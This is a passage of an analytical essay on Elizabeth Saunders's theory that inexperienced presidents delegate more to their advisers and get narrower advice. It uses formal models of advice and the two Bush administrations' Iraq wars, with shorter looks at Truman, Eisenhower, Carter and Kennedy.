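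Overconfidence affects research more directly. Saunders cites Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, who argue that overconfident chief executives spend too little on investigating risky projects because they think their first impression is more precise than it is. In the example above, an adviser who thinks the two shocks equally likely, and who will decide in either case, values the study at 9. If he is 95 per cent sure that the shock is 3, he values it at only about 1.7 and will skip a study that costs 2. But an adviser can be overconfident under any president, so this effect supports Saunders only if an inexperienced president makes advisers more overconfident or leaves more of their overconfidence uncorrected. The first possibility rests on the research about power, while psychologists' findings about accountability to a knowledgeable audience make the second seem likely.

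Saunders also argues that advisers who control a problem tend to define it narrowly. An army might declare that it doesn't do nation building and plan only for the battle. This is her strongest reason because it requires no psychological bias. People who are free to choose what to investigate usually start with what matters to their own aims. This argument also reduces the conflict with the standard models, which usually treat information as a single number that an adviser either knows or doesn't know. Such models leave no room for an adviser who knows a great deal about capturing a capital and very little about running it. Discretion could encourage research on capturing the capital while discouraging research on running it.

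A further reason, shown in the table above, is that discretion encourages the adviser to do the study only if he would lose that discretion by not doing it. If the adviser will make the decision either way, the study is worth 9 to him, the same as if the leader were going to take over the decision. An inexperienced president who can't tell a well-researched plan from a poor one can hardly make discretion depend on research. He is likely to give his advisers discretion whether or not they do the research, which gives them no added reason to do it.

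Hirsch and Shotts reach a related conclusion by a different route, distinguishing information that is useful for many policies from information that is useful for only one. For example, knowing how to save money in the health system can help with almost any reform, while knowing how to design a public insurance plan helps only those who want one. If a committee's work is useful for any policy, the chamber can use it in a bill of its own, so a closed rule, which bars amendments, encourages the committee to do the work. If the work is useful for only one policy, the chamber would lose its benefit by amending the bill. The committee then doesn't need a closed rule, and it has a reason to make its bill good enough that the chamber will accept it despite disagreeing with parts of it. A closed rule weakens that reason because the committee can get more of what it wants without the effort. When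 research takes a moderate amount of effort, the committee does it only if the chamber can amend the bill.

Much of a war plan is of this second kind. A detailed scheme for running a country with a small force is of limited use to someone who wants to send a large one. Advisers therefore have more reason to do such research well when they need the president's approval than when they already have control. In Hirsch and Shotts's model, however, everyone can see how good the committee's work is. An adviser gains nothing by improving a plan in ways the president won't notice, so the incentive depends on the president being able to recognise quality.

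These arguments support Saunders's prediction for advisers who can act on their preferred policy without further study, but support it less for cautious advisers. An adviser who prefers to leave things alone may give up on an investigation if he thinks the president will demand a great deal before approving any change. And an adviser who cares about the result always has some reason to investigate, whoever decides, so the study always has some value in the example. Saunders's prediction that the search will be narrow is better supported than the prediction that there will be little search overall.

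### Leaders who keep the decision

An adviser with no authority to decide can still mislead a leader into war. In *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) models two countries that bargain over something worth 1. The leader of the first country doesn't know how strong his own army is, but his intelligence agency and the other country do. Davis makes the unrealistic assumption that the other country knows so that any war must result from how information flows inside the first government. The agency cares more about victory than the leader does.

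To put numbers on it, suppose that a strong army would win 70 per cent of the time and a medium one 50 per cent, and that war costs each side 0.1. The other country will settle for 0.2 if it faces the strong army and for 0.4 if it faces the medium one, since that is what it expects to get by fighting. If the agency values victory at 1.5, it prefers war to either settlement, so it reports a strong army in both cases. (If the army were hopelessly weak, the agency would admit it, because it doesn't want to lose.)

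The leader knows that the agency does this. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the army really is strong. If he offers 0.4, the other side accepts and he keeps 0.6. If he offers 0.2, he keeps 0.8 when the army is strong and gets a war worth 0.4 to him when it is medium, for an average of 0.64. This is more than 0.6, so he offers 0.2, with a 40 per cent chance of war. If the agency had shared his preferences, it would have told him the truth and he would have settled peacefully.

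The leader in Davis's model doubts what his advisers tell him, but he still can't tell how strong his army is. A leader who could judge that for himself would avoid the war, though the model doesn't include the leader's experience. Donald Trump regularly ignored intelligence briefings, and many of his senior officials disagreed with him about foreign policy. Davis speculates that Trump's neglect of the briefings may have been partly strategic, because advice from people with different aims is less likely to be honest. If so, an inexperienced leader who distrusts his advisers may end up poorly informed without giving them much power.

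*Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa 2024) examines advisers who prefer to leave things as they are. In one example, an intelligence chief thinks that assassinating terrorist leaders does little good, so he may decide not to look for a target when the head of government presses him for the target's location. In the paper's model, an adviser can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, and he gets a reward for disclosing it. Evidence from a more competent adviser is more reliable, so the leader changes policy further in response. A competent adviser who dislikes change therefore has more to lose by disclosing evidence.

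Suppose the adviser wants no change at all, loses the square of any change, and gets a reward of 0.25 for disclosing his evidence, which points to a change of 0.8. If he is moderately competent, the leader makes half that change, 0.4. The adviser loses 0.16, which is less than the reward, so he discloses. If he is highly competent, the leader makes four-fifths of the change, 0.64. The adviser would lose about 0.41, which is more than the reward, so he doesn't disclose. Across all the evidence that might turn up, the moderately competent adviser reduces the leader's expected loss by about 4.1 per cent and the highly competent one by about 3.4 per cent. With a large enough reward for disclosure, the leader would do better with the more competent adviser.

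Forcing advisers to disclose what they know works if they already have the information. But when advisers can choose whether to gather it, Denisenko and colleagues find that forced disclosure leads sufficiently competent advisers to stop gathering it. In the example, neither adviser would investigate. This complicates the case for experienced leaders, because a president who gets his advisers to tell him everything they know may discourage some of them from learning things he could use against their preferences.

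The result applies best to officials who oppose a war and come across evidence in favour of it, and poorly to advisers who, whatever the facts, want more force than the president does. Denisenko and colleagues report that when an adviser's aims differ from the leader's by a fixed amount, more competent advisers disclose more. Rumsfeld and Cheney wanted to change the status quo in 2003, so the model is not a reason to think Bush should have picked less competent advisers.

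### Who controlled the decisions in the two wars

The journalist Peter Baker, whom Saunders quotes, writes that George W. Bush saw himself as an "MBA president" who picked good people and left them to their work. Saunders argues that Bush's inexperience made this delegation credible, because his advisers could expect him not to take the work back. The management style alone isn't evidence for her argument, since an experienced president could delegate in the same way.

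On 4 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, Douglas Feith, an under secretary of defense, briefed Bush and the National Security Council on plans for postwar Iraq. Bob Woodward described the briefing as "a lot of abstract political science". Bush said little, except that he wanted information on how the United States would deal with the Iraqi military and intelligence services. The next day General Tommy Franks, who would command the invasion, gave his last presentation before the war. Bush asked about the postwar plans, and Franks answered that there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns. According to Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's history of the invasion, the answer seemed to satisfy Bush, and there was little follow-up.

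Saunders treats the briefings as evidence that the information was not invertible, since briefing alone could not make Bush understand the risks. That is plausible for Feith's presentation, but Franks's answer contained too little for even an expert to work out a better policy from it. An expert would, however, have realised how little it contained. Bush's request about the Iraqi military was sensible, but he made it when very little time was left to find an answer and change the plan.

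By then Rumsfeld had secured control of postwar planning for the Pentagon. He wanted to make the armed forces leaner, and Saunders argues that he defined the mission to fit that goal. Research concentrated on how a small force could overthrow Saddam, while nobody tested the optimistic assumptions about what would follow or prepared for the worst outcomes. James Fallows thought that Rumsfeld, at the height of his influence, was careless about his practical obligations. The apparent success of a small force in Afghanistan had given Rumsfeld a favourable first impression of the approach, which encouraged overconfidence.

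This fits the prediction that advisers search narrowly better than the prediction that they search little. Officials planned successfully for some humanitarian emergencies, so they could prepare for the aftermath of the invasion when they saw this as part of their job. Rumsfeld also had the kind of discretion that least encourages research, since Saunders reports no sign that he had to plan thoroughly to keep control of the planning. But Rumsfeld wasn't the only one who narrowed the question, because Bush's own dislike of nation building had removed one of the main options.

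Cheney seems to have expected this freedom from the beginning. Baker writes that when Cheney considered becoming vice president, he surely understood that Bush's lack of knowledge and interest in details would leave him "plenty of room to maneuver". In August 2002 Cheney gave an aggressive speech to the Veterans of Foreign Wars. Bush was reportedly displeased, but he told Rice to raise it with Cheney instead of doing so himself. At one of their weekly lunches, Cheney asked Bush about Saddam, "Are you going to take care of this guy or not?"

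That question also shows that the decision to invade remained Bush's. Ari Fleischer, his first press secretary, thought Bush nearly always agreed with Cheney and Rumsfeld about objectives but with Rice and Powell about how to achieve them. If Fleischer was right, Bush's advisers had less control over methods than Saunders suggests, at least on matters such as diplomacy. Fleischer's description doesn't fit postwar planning, where Rumsfeld's method prevailed.

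Under Bush, some of the power went to whoever could win fights inside the government. Kim Holmes, an assistant secretary of state at the time, told the political scientist Stephen Dyson that a novice lacks the independent knowledge to choose between experienced rivals and enforce that choice. Bush usually left Rice to deal with the rivalries, but she had much less experience than Cheney and Rumsfeld, who often bypassed her.

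When Bush did intervene forcefully and take the decision back, he lacked the knowledge to carry it out well. After the first failures of the occupation, he gave authority to a new administrator, L. Paul Bremer. By then Bush had come to hope for a democratic Iraq, but the government had prepared for a short stay and had few resources for rebuilding institutions. Saunders argues that Bush didn't allow for how hard it would be to change course so suddenly, and that he gave Bremer ambiguous instructions.

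The elder Bush delegated too, particularly to the military, but he kept tighter control of the main decisions. According to Woodward, Cheney and Powell often came back from meetings with him in 1990 asking each other what had been decided and what they were supposed to do, and they frequently had to wait to hear it from Scowcroft or on television. Bush also set the limits of the problem himself. Before the war began, he dictated a note about how to avoid "overkill" and the need to watch for when the military objectives had been met.

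Cheney and Powell went through the October attack plan in detail and took its weaknesses to the president, even though he kept tight control that autumn. This is some evidence for Saunders and against the standard models, which predict that tight control discourages advisers from gathering information. But a general staff plans attacks whether or not the president listens to it. The confusion after meetings was a real problem, because people can't prepare properly if they don't know what the president has decided.

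Cheney is the most useful single case because he served both Bushes. Baker reports Powell's theory that Cheney had not changed much. Cheney had often expressed similar ideas as defence secretary, but the elder Bush was sure of himself on foreign policy and had other experienced people around him, while nobody contained Cheney under the younger Bush. The elder Bush thought that Cheney's views had become much more hard-line and that he had built "his own empire", but told his biographer, "it's not Cheney's fault, it's the president's fault."

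Powell had lost many arguments to Cheney, and the elder Bush was talking about his own son's government, so neither was a neutral witness. They disagreed about whether Cheney himself had changed, but both thought he had more power under the younger Bush because the president let him have it. The son's inexperience probably accounts for only part of the difference, because Cheney was now vice president rather than defence secretary, and the attacks of 2001 had made his views more widely acceptable.

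## How inexperience narrows the range of advice

George W. Bush had one adviser with the standing to argue against Cheney and Rumsfeld over Iraq. Colin Powell, his secretary of state, had been the country's top military officer during the first war with Iraq and was sceptical about a second. An inexperienced president seems to need such a person more than other presidents, because he can't think of all the objections himself. But Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* that he will also find it harder to make use of one.

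### Group polarization

Suppose there are six good arguments for an invasion and six equally good ones against it. Four advisers each know four of the arguments in favour, though not the same four, and all know the same two against. They all come to the meeting mildly in favour of war. After they have talked, everyone knows all six arguments for the invasion but still only two against, so they leave more convinced, although nobody has said anything false. A fifth adviser who knew the other four objections would have made the two sides even.

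Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, a tendency psychologists call group polarization. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Group Polarization in Board Decisions about Strategic Change*, trace the idea to a 1961 graduate thesis by Stoner, who found that people made riskier decisions after discussing them. Discussion can also make cautious groups more cautious. The shortage of opposing arguments is one cause. Another is that people want the group's approval, so those who agree with the majority speak confidently and those who disagree tend to keep quiet, which makes the shortage worse.

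Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from business. Zhu (2013), in *Group polarization on corporate boards*, studied acquisition premiums, the amounts companies pay above market price to buy other companies. When directors' earlier deals inclined them toward a fairly high premium, the board approved an even higher one, and when those deals inclined them toward a low premium, it approved an even lower one. This polarization was weaker when directors in the minority had more expertise. Zhu's dissertation, *Group Polarization on Corporate Boards*, used records of Fortune 500 directors from 1991 to 2006 and found less polarization when the minority had more power or more experience of that kind of decision relative to the majority.

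Zhu inferred what directors thought before a meeting from the decisions they had seen on other boards, so these results are indirect evidence about discussion. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2,537 Chinese companies deciding how far to change strategy when their performance declined. But the two studies suggest different remedies. Polarization was weaker on Zhu's boards when directors were demographically similar, and on the Chinese boards when more directors were women. Zhu's boards polarized more when they had more influence over management, while the Chinese boards polarized less when they had more power relative to the chief executive.

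Diversity in general therefore does not reliably solve the problem. Saunders relies on a narrower finding, that dissent helps more when it comes from people who know the subject well. Powell had that knowledge, but he fits Zhu's finding about power less closely because he soon lost much of his influence in the administration.

### What a respected dissenter costs

A president who appoints a famous sceptic gives him inside information and a public platform, so people will listen if he later resigns in protest. Every president takes this risk, but Saunders thinks it is greater for an inexperienced one, because an open disagreement with a respected expert would confirm voters' existing doubts about him. The public could see the elder Bush's rejection of Powell's advice as a disagreement between two experienced men, but when his son rejected Powell's advice, people could reasonably question whether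 he knew enough to do so.

The president can avoid this embarrassment by deferring to the adviser, who then gets his way, whether or not he is right, because a quarrel would be too damaging. The president can also exclude the adviser from the important discussions, but this wastes the independent judgment that made him worth appointing. In both cases the president decides without properly weighing the argument.

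Saunders predicts that inexperienced presidents are more likely to marginalize people with different views. But she also allows for undue deference, so a dissenter with too little influence and one with too much would both seem to fit this part of her theory, which makes it hard to refute. Better evidence against it would be an inexperienced president who regularly listened to a famous dissenter, sometimes overruled him, and suffered little for it.

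### Bargaining for public support

Presidents can also bargain with a potential dissenter. Saunders (2015), in *War and the Inner Circle*, points out that most voters know little about foreign policy and take their cues from prominent officials and politicians. Dissent among these people can act as a "fire alarm" that alerts the public to a problem. A president therefore has reason to change the policy or offer other concessions to win over the people whom voters would believe.

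*Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War* (Saunders 2018) combines a survey experiment with a study of Barack Obama's 2009 decision to send more troops to Afghanistan. Saunders argues that presidents bargain with the advisers whose support or opposition would most affect public opinion. If she is right, voters may never hear the most damaging criticism, because the president has already made a deal with the people who could voice it. Public unity in an administration would then be poor evidence that its members agree.

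Saunders developed the argument in a book, and Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024) is the transcript of an event where she presented it. When Obama announced the Afghan surge at West Point, his national security team sat in the front row and supported it, although they had disagreed widely about what to do. Saunders attributes such unity to bargaining, and rejects the idea that Washington's foreign-policy elite simply shares a preference for war.

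Karlin and Burrows (2026) review the book in *Elizabeth Saunders' "The Insiders' Game"* and discuss what Obama gave up. The military wanted a large counterinsurgency campaign, while Vice President Joe Biden wanted a narrower effort against terrorists. Obama compromised by sending about 30,000 troops and announcing when they would start to leave. He had his senior advisers read the strategy and told them to object then or support it wholeheartedly. Burrows, a former CIA analyst, doubts that Obama needed to compromise to protect his domestic programme, since Democrats controlled Congress and later passed his health reform without Republican votes. Saunders thinks Obama cared more about keeping his team together, especially Robert Gates, the defence secretary he had retained from the Bush administration.

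The book explains these bargains mainly by party. Democratic presidents fear looking weak, so they often appoint hawkish officials, whom they then have to satisfy. Republican presidents who want a war need support from doves, and can often get it with minor procedural concessions, such as asking Congress or the United Nations for authorization. Obama was both a Democrat and fairly new to foreign policy, so we can't tell from his case whether party or inexperience made him bargain.

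Bargaining with advisers also differs from taking their advice. A sceptic who fears a chaotic occupation might agree to support a war if the president first goes to the United Nations. The president gains a valuable endorsement, but a chaotic occupation remains just as likely.

### Choosing between a loyal adviser and a better-informed one

Even if dissent had no political consequences, consulting more people could make advice worse. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed adviser whose aims differ more from his own, or both. The best policy is a number between 0 and 1, which nobody knows. The leader and the informed adviser each get an equally reliable clue that suggests a high or a low number, and the loyal adviser gets a less reliable one. The leader knows how far each adviser's aims are from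 his own, but the advisers can lie and he can't check their reports.

For example, suppose the loyal adviser misreads his clue one time in ten and wants a policy 0.05 higher than the leader does, while the informed adviser wants one 0.12 higher. If the leader consults only the informed adviser, changing a report from "low" to "high" raises the leader's choice by 0.25. When the clue is low, the informed adviser tells the truth because an honest report leaves the policy, on average, 0.12 below what he wants, while a lie would put it 0.13 above.

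If the leader also listens to the loyal adviser, each report has less influence. A lie by the better-informed adviser now raises the policy by only about 0.22, from 0.12 below that adviser's aim to 0.10 above it. Because this brings the policy slightly closer to his aim, he lies, and the leader no longer gets honest advice from him.

When consulting an adviser costs almost nothing, the leader's best choice depends on how far the informed adviser's aims are from his own:

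| Distance between the informed adviser's aims and the leader's | Whom the leader should consult | Leader's expected loss (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both | 0.037 |
| 0.12 | Only the informed adviser | 0.042 |
| 0.13 | Only the loyal adviser | 0.047 |

With no adviser, the leader would lose 0.056. As the informed adviser's aims move away from the leader's, the leader first drops the loyal adviser, though nothing about him has changed, and later replaces the informed adviser with him. Migrow and colleagues call these changes reversals. They find the same order when advisers can sometimes lie, although the leader then keeps both advisers a little longer.

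The leader may also be unsure whether the informed adviser shares his aims. If he becomes more confident that they share the same aims, he can have a reason to add the loyal adviser. He then accepts that the informed adviser may be unhelpful if their aims differ, because the loyal adviser's honest report makes up for it.

Migrow and colleagues see Obama's decision to keep Gates as an example of preferring expertise to loyalty. They contrast Obama with Jimmy Carter, who distrusted Washington and relied on aides from Georgia. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, since nobody measured how much the advisers' aims differed from the presidents'.

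The model implies that a more knowledgeable leader would hear the truth from fewer advisers whose aims differ from his, which is awkward for Saunders. If there are *n* equally reliable clues in total, including the leader's own, one report moves his choice by 1/(*n* + 2), and an adviser is honest only if his aims are within half that distance of the leader's. A leader with one clue of his own can trust an informed adviser whose aims are up to 0.125 away. With three clues of his own, the limit falls to about 0.083.

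A leader with three clues would also need advisers less. His expected loss without an adviser is 0.033, lower than the 0.042 of a leader who has one clue and an honest, informed adviser. Saunders's experienced president can also question his advisers and may catch a lie, which nobody in the model can do. Migrow and colleagues suspect that a second adviser would encourage honesty if advisers cared about their reputations and the leader could compare their reports.

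They suggest that the cost of consulting an adviser may represent political capital, which a weakened leader has less of. As this cost rises, the leader in their model relies on a single adviser. Both advisers are equally costly to consult in the model, but if Saunders is right, an inexperienced president uses more political capital to consult the respected dissenter than the loyal adviser. He might then choose the loyal adviser even when the dissenter knows more and would tell him the truth.

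### Advice that sounds certain

If one jar holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from the first jar, even though they have no particular reason to expect fewer red balls in the second. This dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion because the bet on the first jar is risky too.

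Saunders suggests in *No Substitute for Experience* that inexperienced leaders may be more averse to ambiguity, which would give advisers a reason to make their proposals sound precise. For example, a planner who thinks the chance of a long insurgency is between 10 and 60 per cent might tell the president it is about 20 per cent. The president could then choose this planner's proposal over a better one that was presented with more uncertainty.

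She acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether experience reduces ambiguity aversion, and she recommends studying this effect in people who have held high office. But her prediction about advisers could be right even if experience has no such effect. A president who can't judge an estimate also can't tell whether its precision is justified, so advisers can exaggerate their certainty with less risk of being caught.

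A president may also hear more certainty because of whom he consults. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub examined 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises. He argues that some advisers specialize in an adversary's military strength, which is easier to assess, and others in its politics, which are harder to assess. An adviser's position affected both what he discussed and how much uncertainty he conveyed. A president who sidelines his diplomats may therefore hear less about uncertainty, even if his other advisers report honestly.

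For the 2003 war, Saunders relies partly on a senior official who told the journalist George Packer that nobody tells a president he has no clothes on "and persists". The official thought this applied to any president but was worse under Bush. His remark concerns reluctance to bring a president bad news, which is different from giving him false precision. General Franks's definite-sounding answer about "lord mayors" is a better example of false precision.

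Bush's inexperience was probably only one reason that doubts were discouraged. Many people saw him as instinctive, stubborn and willing to take risks, and an experienced president with the same temperament might also have discouraged doubts. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues that officials had their own psychological need to play down the costs of the occupation, because a closer look might have shown them that the war was too risky.

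### Powell in the two wars

Powell dominated the press conference at which Bush announced his appointment. Shortly before Bush's inauguration in 2001, the journalist James Traub predicted that Powell might become a "regent in foreign affairs". He thought Bush would find it hard to fire Powell or perhaps even to overrule him. Bush chose Rumsfeld partly as a counterweight, and Powell lost influence almost at once. People were discussing the danger that Powell would overshadow Bush even before the two had disagreed about Iraq in office, which supports Saunders's argument.

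In the summer of 2002 Powell raised his concerns about an invasion but had little success, according to the review by Karlin, a former Pentagon official. His main achievement was persuading Bush to involve the United Nations. On 13 January 2003 Bush met Powell alone in the Oval Office and asked, "Are you with me on this?" When Powell said he was, Bush replied, "Time to put your war uniform on." The next month Powell, whose reputation as a sceptic made him an especially useful advocate, presented the American case against Iraq to the Security Council.

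Powell was both excluded and bargained with. He had little influence over whether to invade or how to run Iraq afterwards, but he won a concession on procedure and gave Bush his public support in return. This bargain also fits the argument about party in *The Insiders' Game*, since a Republican president who wanted a war would have valued Powell's endorsement regardless of the president's own experience. Bush may also have set aside Powell's objections simply because he agreed with Cheney and Rumsfeld about Saddam.

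In 1990 Powell preferred containing Saddam to attacking him. He complained that the collegial atmosphere of the elder Bush's inner circle made it hard to object. But in October Cheney suggested that Powell bring his proposal to a private meeting with the president that he did not usually attend. Bush was also in frequent contact with foreign leaders, some of whom opposed his plans. The political scientist Stanley Renshon concluded that people could easily have pressed alternatives on Bush.

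Powell had some chance to put his case to both George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, but he changed neither president's mind about going to war. His influence differed more clearly over how the wars should end and what should follow. In February 1991, Powell and other military leaders worried that the war was becoming so one-sided that continuing it would be morally dangerous, and George H. W. Bush listened. The journalist Rick Atkinson described Bush as the engineer driving the train and Powell as the brakeman. Saunders describes no comparable influence for Powell over the postwar planning of 2003.

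Even this is weak evidence that the elder Bush handled dissent well. Bush had only ever intended to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, so Powell was encouraging him to do something he already favoured. Cheney also supported the decision to stop.

The comparison between 1991 and 2003 also complicates the idea that a good decision requires a variety of opinions. Saunders acknowledges that the conditions for groupthink, such as cohesion and collegiality, were more evident in 1991. Yet the 1991 administration appears to have judged the risks better than the quarrelsome administration of 2003.

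Disagreement may do little good if it never reaches the president in a form he can use. Mintz and Wayne describe polythink, the opposite of groupthink, in which members of a divided group compete, withhold information and present facts selectively. Such a group may consider fewer options because its members exclude some early to keep the argument manageable. A powerful faction can also push out its opponents, and Mintz and Wayne cite Powell's ostracism and eventual resignation as an example. They also describe paralysis as a result of polythink, but that doesn't fit the decision to invade.

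The younger Bush's advisers fought over power and how to deal with Saddam, but those fights did not lead anyone to test the assumptions about the occupation. The elder Bush's team had fewer open disputes, but its members broadly agreed on a limited aim, so a dissenter would have had less to correct.

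## Other explanations of the Iraq decisions, and evidence from other presidencies

The president's inexperience is only one possible reason why such an experienced government gave so little thought to occupying Iraq. Saunders considers several others in *No Substitute for Experience*. Most of them better explain why the Bush administration wanted a war than why it prepared so poorly for the aftermath.

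### Rival explanations of 2003

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made leaving Saddam in power seem more dangerous. Suppose again that a successful war is worth +100 to the country and a failed one −100. If staying out is worth 0, war makes sense only when the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If staying out is worth −80, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. A frightened government could therefore choose war while knowing the odds were poor. But planning that raised the chance of success from 40 to 55 per cent would add 30 to the value of the war in both cases, so fear of staying out doesn't justify skipping the planning.

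Saunders makes a similar point without the numbers. Even if doing nothing seemed more harmful after the attacks, that doesn't explain why officials misjudged what an invasion would cost or how likely it was to succeed. She adds that the elder Bush reacted emotionally to Saddam's seizure of Kuwait, so doing nothing may have seemed harmful to him as well.

The attacks may still have discouraged one kind of research. When staying out looks terrible, hardly any finding about the odds would change the decision, so officials have little reason to study whether to invade, though they have as much reason as ever to study how. The attacks alone also don't explain the choice of Iraq. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, argues that any president might have attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, but that another president, especially Al Gore, would have been much less likely to invade Iraq.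 The attacks probably made the war politically possible, but they don't explain well why officials neglected the occupation.

Bush and his advisers may simply have been hawks who agreed about Saddam. Pfiffner thinks that removing Saddam was a major goal of Bush's own, and that it was largely through will and political skill that Bush overcame the doubts of Powell, many army officers, American allies, and two of his father's closest advisers, Brent Scowcroft and James Baker. If Pfiffner is right, Bush was not an ignorant president led into war by others. Saunders can accept that, because she is explaining why the risks got only a cursory look. Hawkishness alone does not explain this, since a hawk who wants his war to succeed has good reason to plan for what follows.

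Saunders also points out that both Bushes were hawkish Republicans, so hawkishness alone can't explain why their governments behaved differently. This reply is weaker, because the father wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, while the son wanted a new government in Baghdad. She concedes that hawkishness is hard to separate from biases such as overconfidence, because presidents tend to appoint people who think as they do.

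Officials may also have avoided bad news because it might have stopped a war they wanted. Saunders calls this explanation incomplete. She cites James Fallows, who wrote that Bush must have known that the state of Iraq eighteen months after the war would affect his re-election. His advisers didn't face re-election, and some may have thought their careers were nearly over. Bush therefore had more reason than they did to find out what could go wrong.

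That shows why Bush should have wanted to know, but he may have been avoiding bad news himself. Saunders notes that officials planned for some humanitarian emergencies, which suggests they weren't avoiding the whole subject. But they could plan to feed refugees without asking whether the war was a mistake. Avoidance of bad news is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. It is also compatible with Saunders's explanation, since officials can avoid an awkward question more easily when the president doesn't know to ask it. She says Bush's delegation and weak monitoring gave his advisers' biases "extended life". Nobody can tell from these events how much of the neglect a more knowledgeable president would have prevented.

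A public plan for a long occupation would also have undermined the claim that the war would be easy. Saunders answers that the administration was notoriously secretive and might well have expected to keep such plans hidden. It could have hidden a study of how to police Baghdad, though not a much larger army or the request to Congress for the money to keep it in Iraq. Political caution may therefore help explain why the force was small, but it does not explain why nobody privately tested the assumptions behind it.

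The remaining possible explanation is Bush's temperament. *Foreign-Policy Advising* (Haney, 2005) describes how the political scientist Thomas Preston classifies presidents by how much control they want and how much information they need, while also considering their policy experience. Paul Kowert argues that some presidents, such as Eisenhower, do best when their advisers disagree, while others, such as Ronald Reagan, are more comfortable with consensus and a small circle. A president who prefers consensus might hear few objections however much he knew. The two Bushes differed in both temperament and experience, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

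### What two extreme cases can show

The two Bushes are extreme cases, so if a leader's experience matters at all, the effect should be visible in comparing them. They are much weaker evidence about presidents with moderate experience, such as a former senator who spent a few years on a foreign-affairs committee, because a small amount of experience might bring most of the benefit or almost none.

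The comparison also can't rule out that remaining differences between the two wars, such as the task itself, explain their different outcomes. In 1991 the United States drove an army out of a small country and stopped. In 2003 it had to govern a country of about 25 million people whose state it had just destroyed. A government as careful as the one in 1991 would probably still have misjudged more in 2003. The comparison would be fairer if the elder Bush had marched on Baghdad, but his decision not to is part of the case for his judgment. Saunders says that she uses the two wars to illustrate her argument, and they can do little more than that.

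Her evidence about who asked what comes largely from journalists and participants. Bob Woodward published his book on the Gulf War in 1991, soon after the quick victory. The main accounts of planning for the 2003 war appeared from 2004 onwards, when the occupation was in trouble. Hindsight could therefore have biased the accounts of both wars in favour of her argument, because people remember asking hard questions before a success and a president's silence before a failure.

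In 2005, Pfiffner complained that scholars lacked authoritative inside information about the younger Bush's presidency and had only a few insiders' accounts and Woodward's authorized books. Saunders could also use Peter Baker's 2013 history and a 2015 biography with which the elder Bush cooperated, but by then memories were older and reputations more settled. She cites no minutes of the meetings she describes. Minutes would be especially useful for judging the younger Bush's silence, because he may have asked questions that journalists never heard about.

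### The same president four years later

By the end of 2006 Iraq was close to civil war, and Bush had to decide whether to withdraw, carry on or send more troops. He chose to send more, a decision known as the surge. Saunders cites accounts by Baker and the political scientist Peter Feaver in which Bush behaved quite differently from how he had in 2003. In these accounts he asked more questions, challenged his military and civilian advisers, listened to various outside experts, and finally overruled powerful people who opposed the surge.

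Comparing George W. Bush in 2003 and 2007 holds constant much of what differs between him and his father. If he was stubborn and instinctive in 2003, he presumably still was in 2007, so temperament alone can't explain the change. This comparison is the best evidence in Saunders's article that knowledge matters separately from personality.

But more than Bush's knowledge had changed by then. The war was visibly failing, and any president might ask harder questions about a failing policy. Rumsfeld had left the Pentagon, and Bush would never face another election. Feaver also worked on the National Security Council staff while it was reviewing the strategy, so he is not a detached observer. The surge shows that an inexperienced president can learn to supervise his advisers, but not whether Bush learned this from six years in office or from the war's failure.

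Pfiffner reports William Newmann, a political scientist, as finding that most presidents begin with a fairly formal process and eventually rely on a few trusted advisers. According to Haney, Newmann also found that presidents are likely to tighten control over their highest priorities, partly by excluding people. If that is the usual pattern, years in office can make a president better at judging advice but also reduce how much of it he hears.

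### Truman, Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Carter

Saunders also discusses other presidents, in only a few sentences each, to show that her argument applies beyond Republicans and Iraq. Harry Truman became president in April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. He was "totally unbriefed" on Roosevelt's complicated policy towards the Soviet Union, in the words of the historian John Lewis Gaddis, and wanted to look decisive. Saunders argues that he relied too much on his advisers, which accelerated the confrontation with the Soviets but didn't cause it.

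She doesn't mention that Truman and Roosevelt are in some ways a closer comparison than the two Bushes, because the president changed overnight while the war and most of the advisers stayed the same. But Truman's difficulty was partly that nobody had told him what the policy was, which briefings can fix much more easily than a lack of expertise. He was also managing a rivalry rather than deciding whether to start a war.

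Roosevelt was responsible for some of Truman's ignorance. Saunders describes Roosevelt's advisory system as chaotic, with most of the authority in his own hands. His death shows one form of what she calls centralized risk, because only he knew much of the policy. He is an imperfect example, however, because some of his advisers were also experienced. His secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had previously held that post and had also been secretary of state.

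Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, had to manage the threats and bluster of his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. His administration practised brinkmanship, going to the edge of war to make an opponent back down. Saunders suggests that this policy depended on Eisenhower's ability to manage the risk. That is plausible, but a policy that risked nuclear war is an odd example of controlled risk.

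Saunders counts both Jimmy Carter and his advisers as inexperienced, but the description fits Carter better than his cabinet. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had been deputy secretary of defense under Lyndon Johnson, and his secretary of defense, Harold Brown, had run the Air Force. Saunders also names no decision on war that Carter's team got wrong for lack of experience, so although his presidency adds a category to her scheme, it does not test the scheme.

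### Cases that count against the argument

John F. Kennedy played the leading role in resolving the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Saunders treats this as another case of centralized risk and considers Kennedy an experienced president. He had served in the navy and spent fourteen years in Congress, including several on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

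Yet in April 1961, three months after taking office, Kennedy let the CIA land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Haney notes that Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink to explain failures like this one. The CIA's planners were veterans, and Kennedy, whom Saunders counts as experienced, failed to see how weak their plan was. This looks much like the pattern she expects under an inexperienced leader. If Kennedy judged advice better eighteen months later, as Bush seems to have done by 2007, then an early failure in office may teach a president more about judging advice than his earlier career did.

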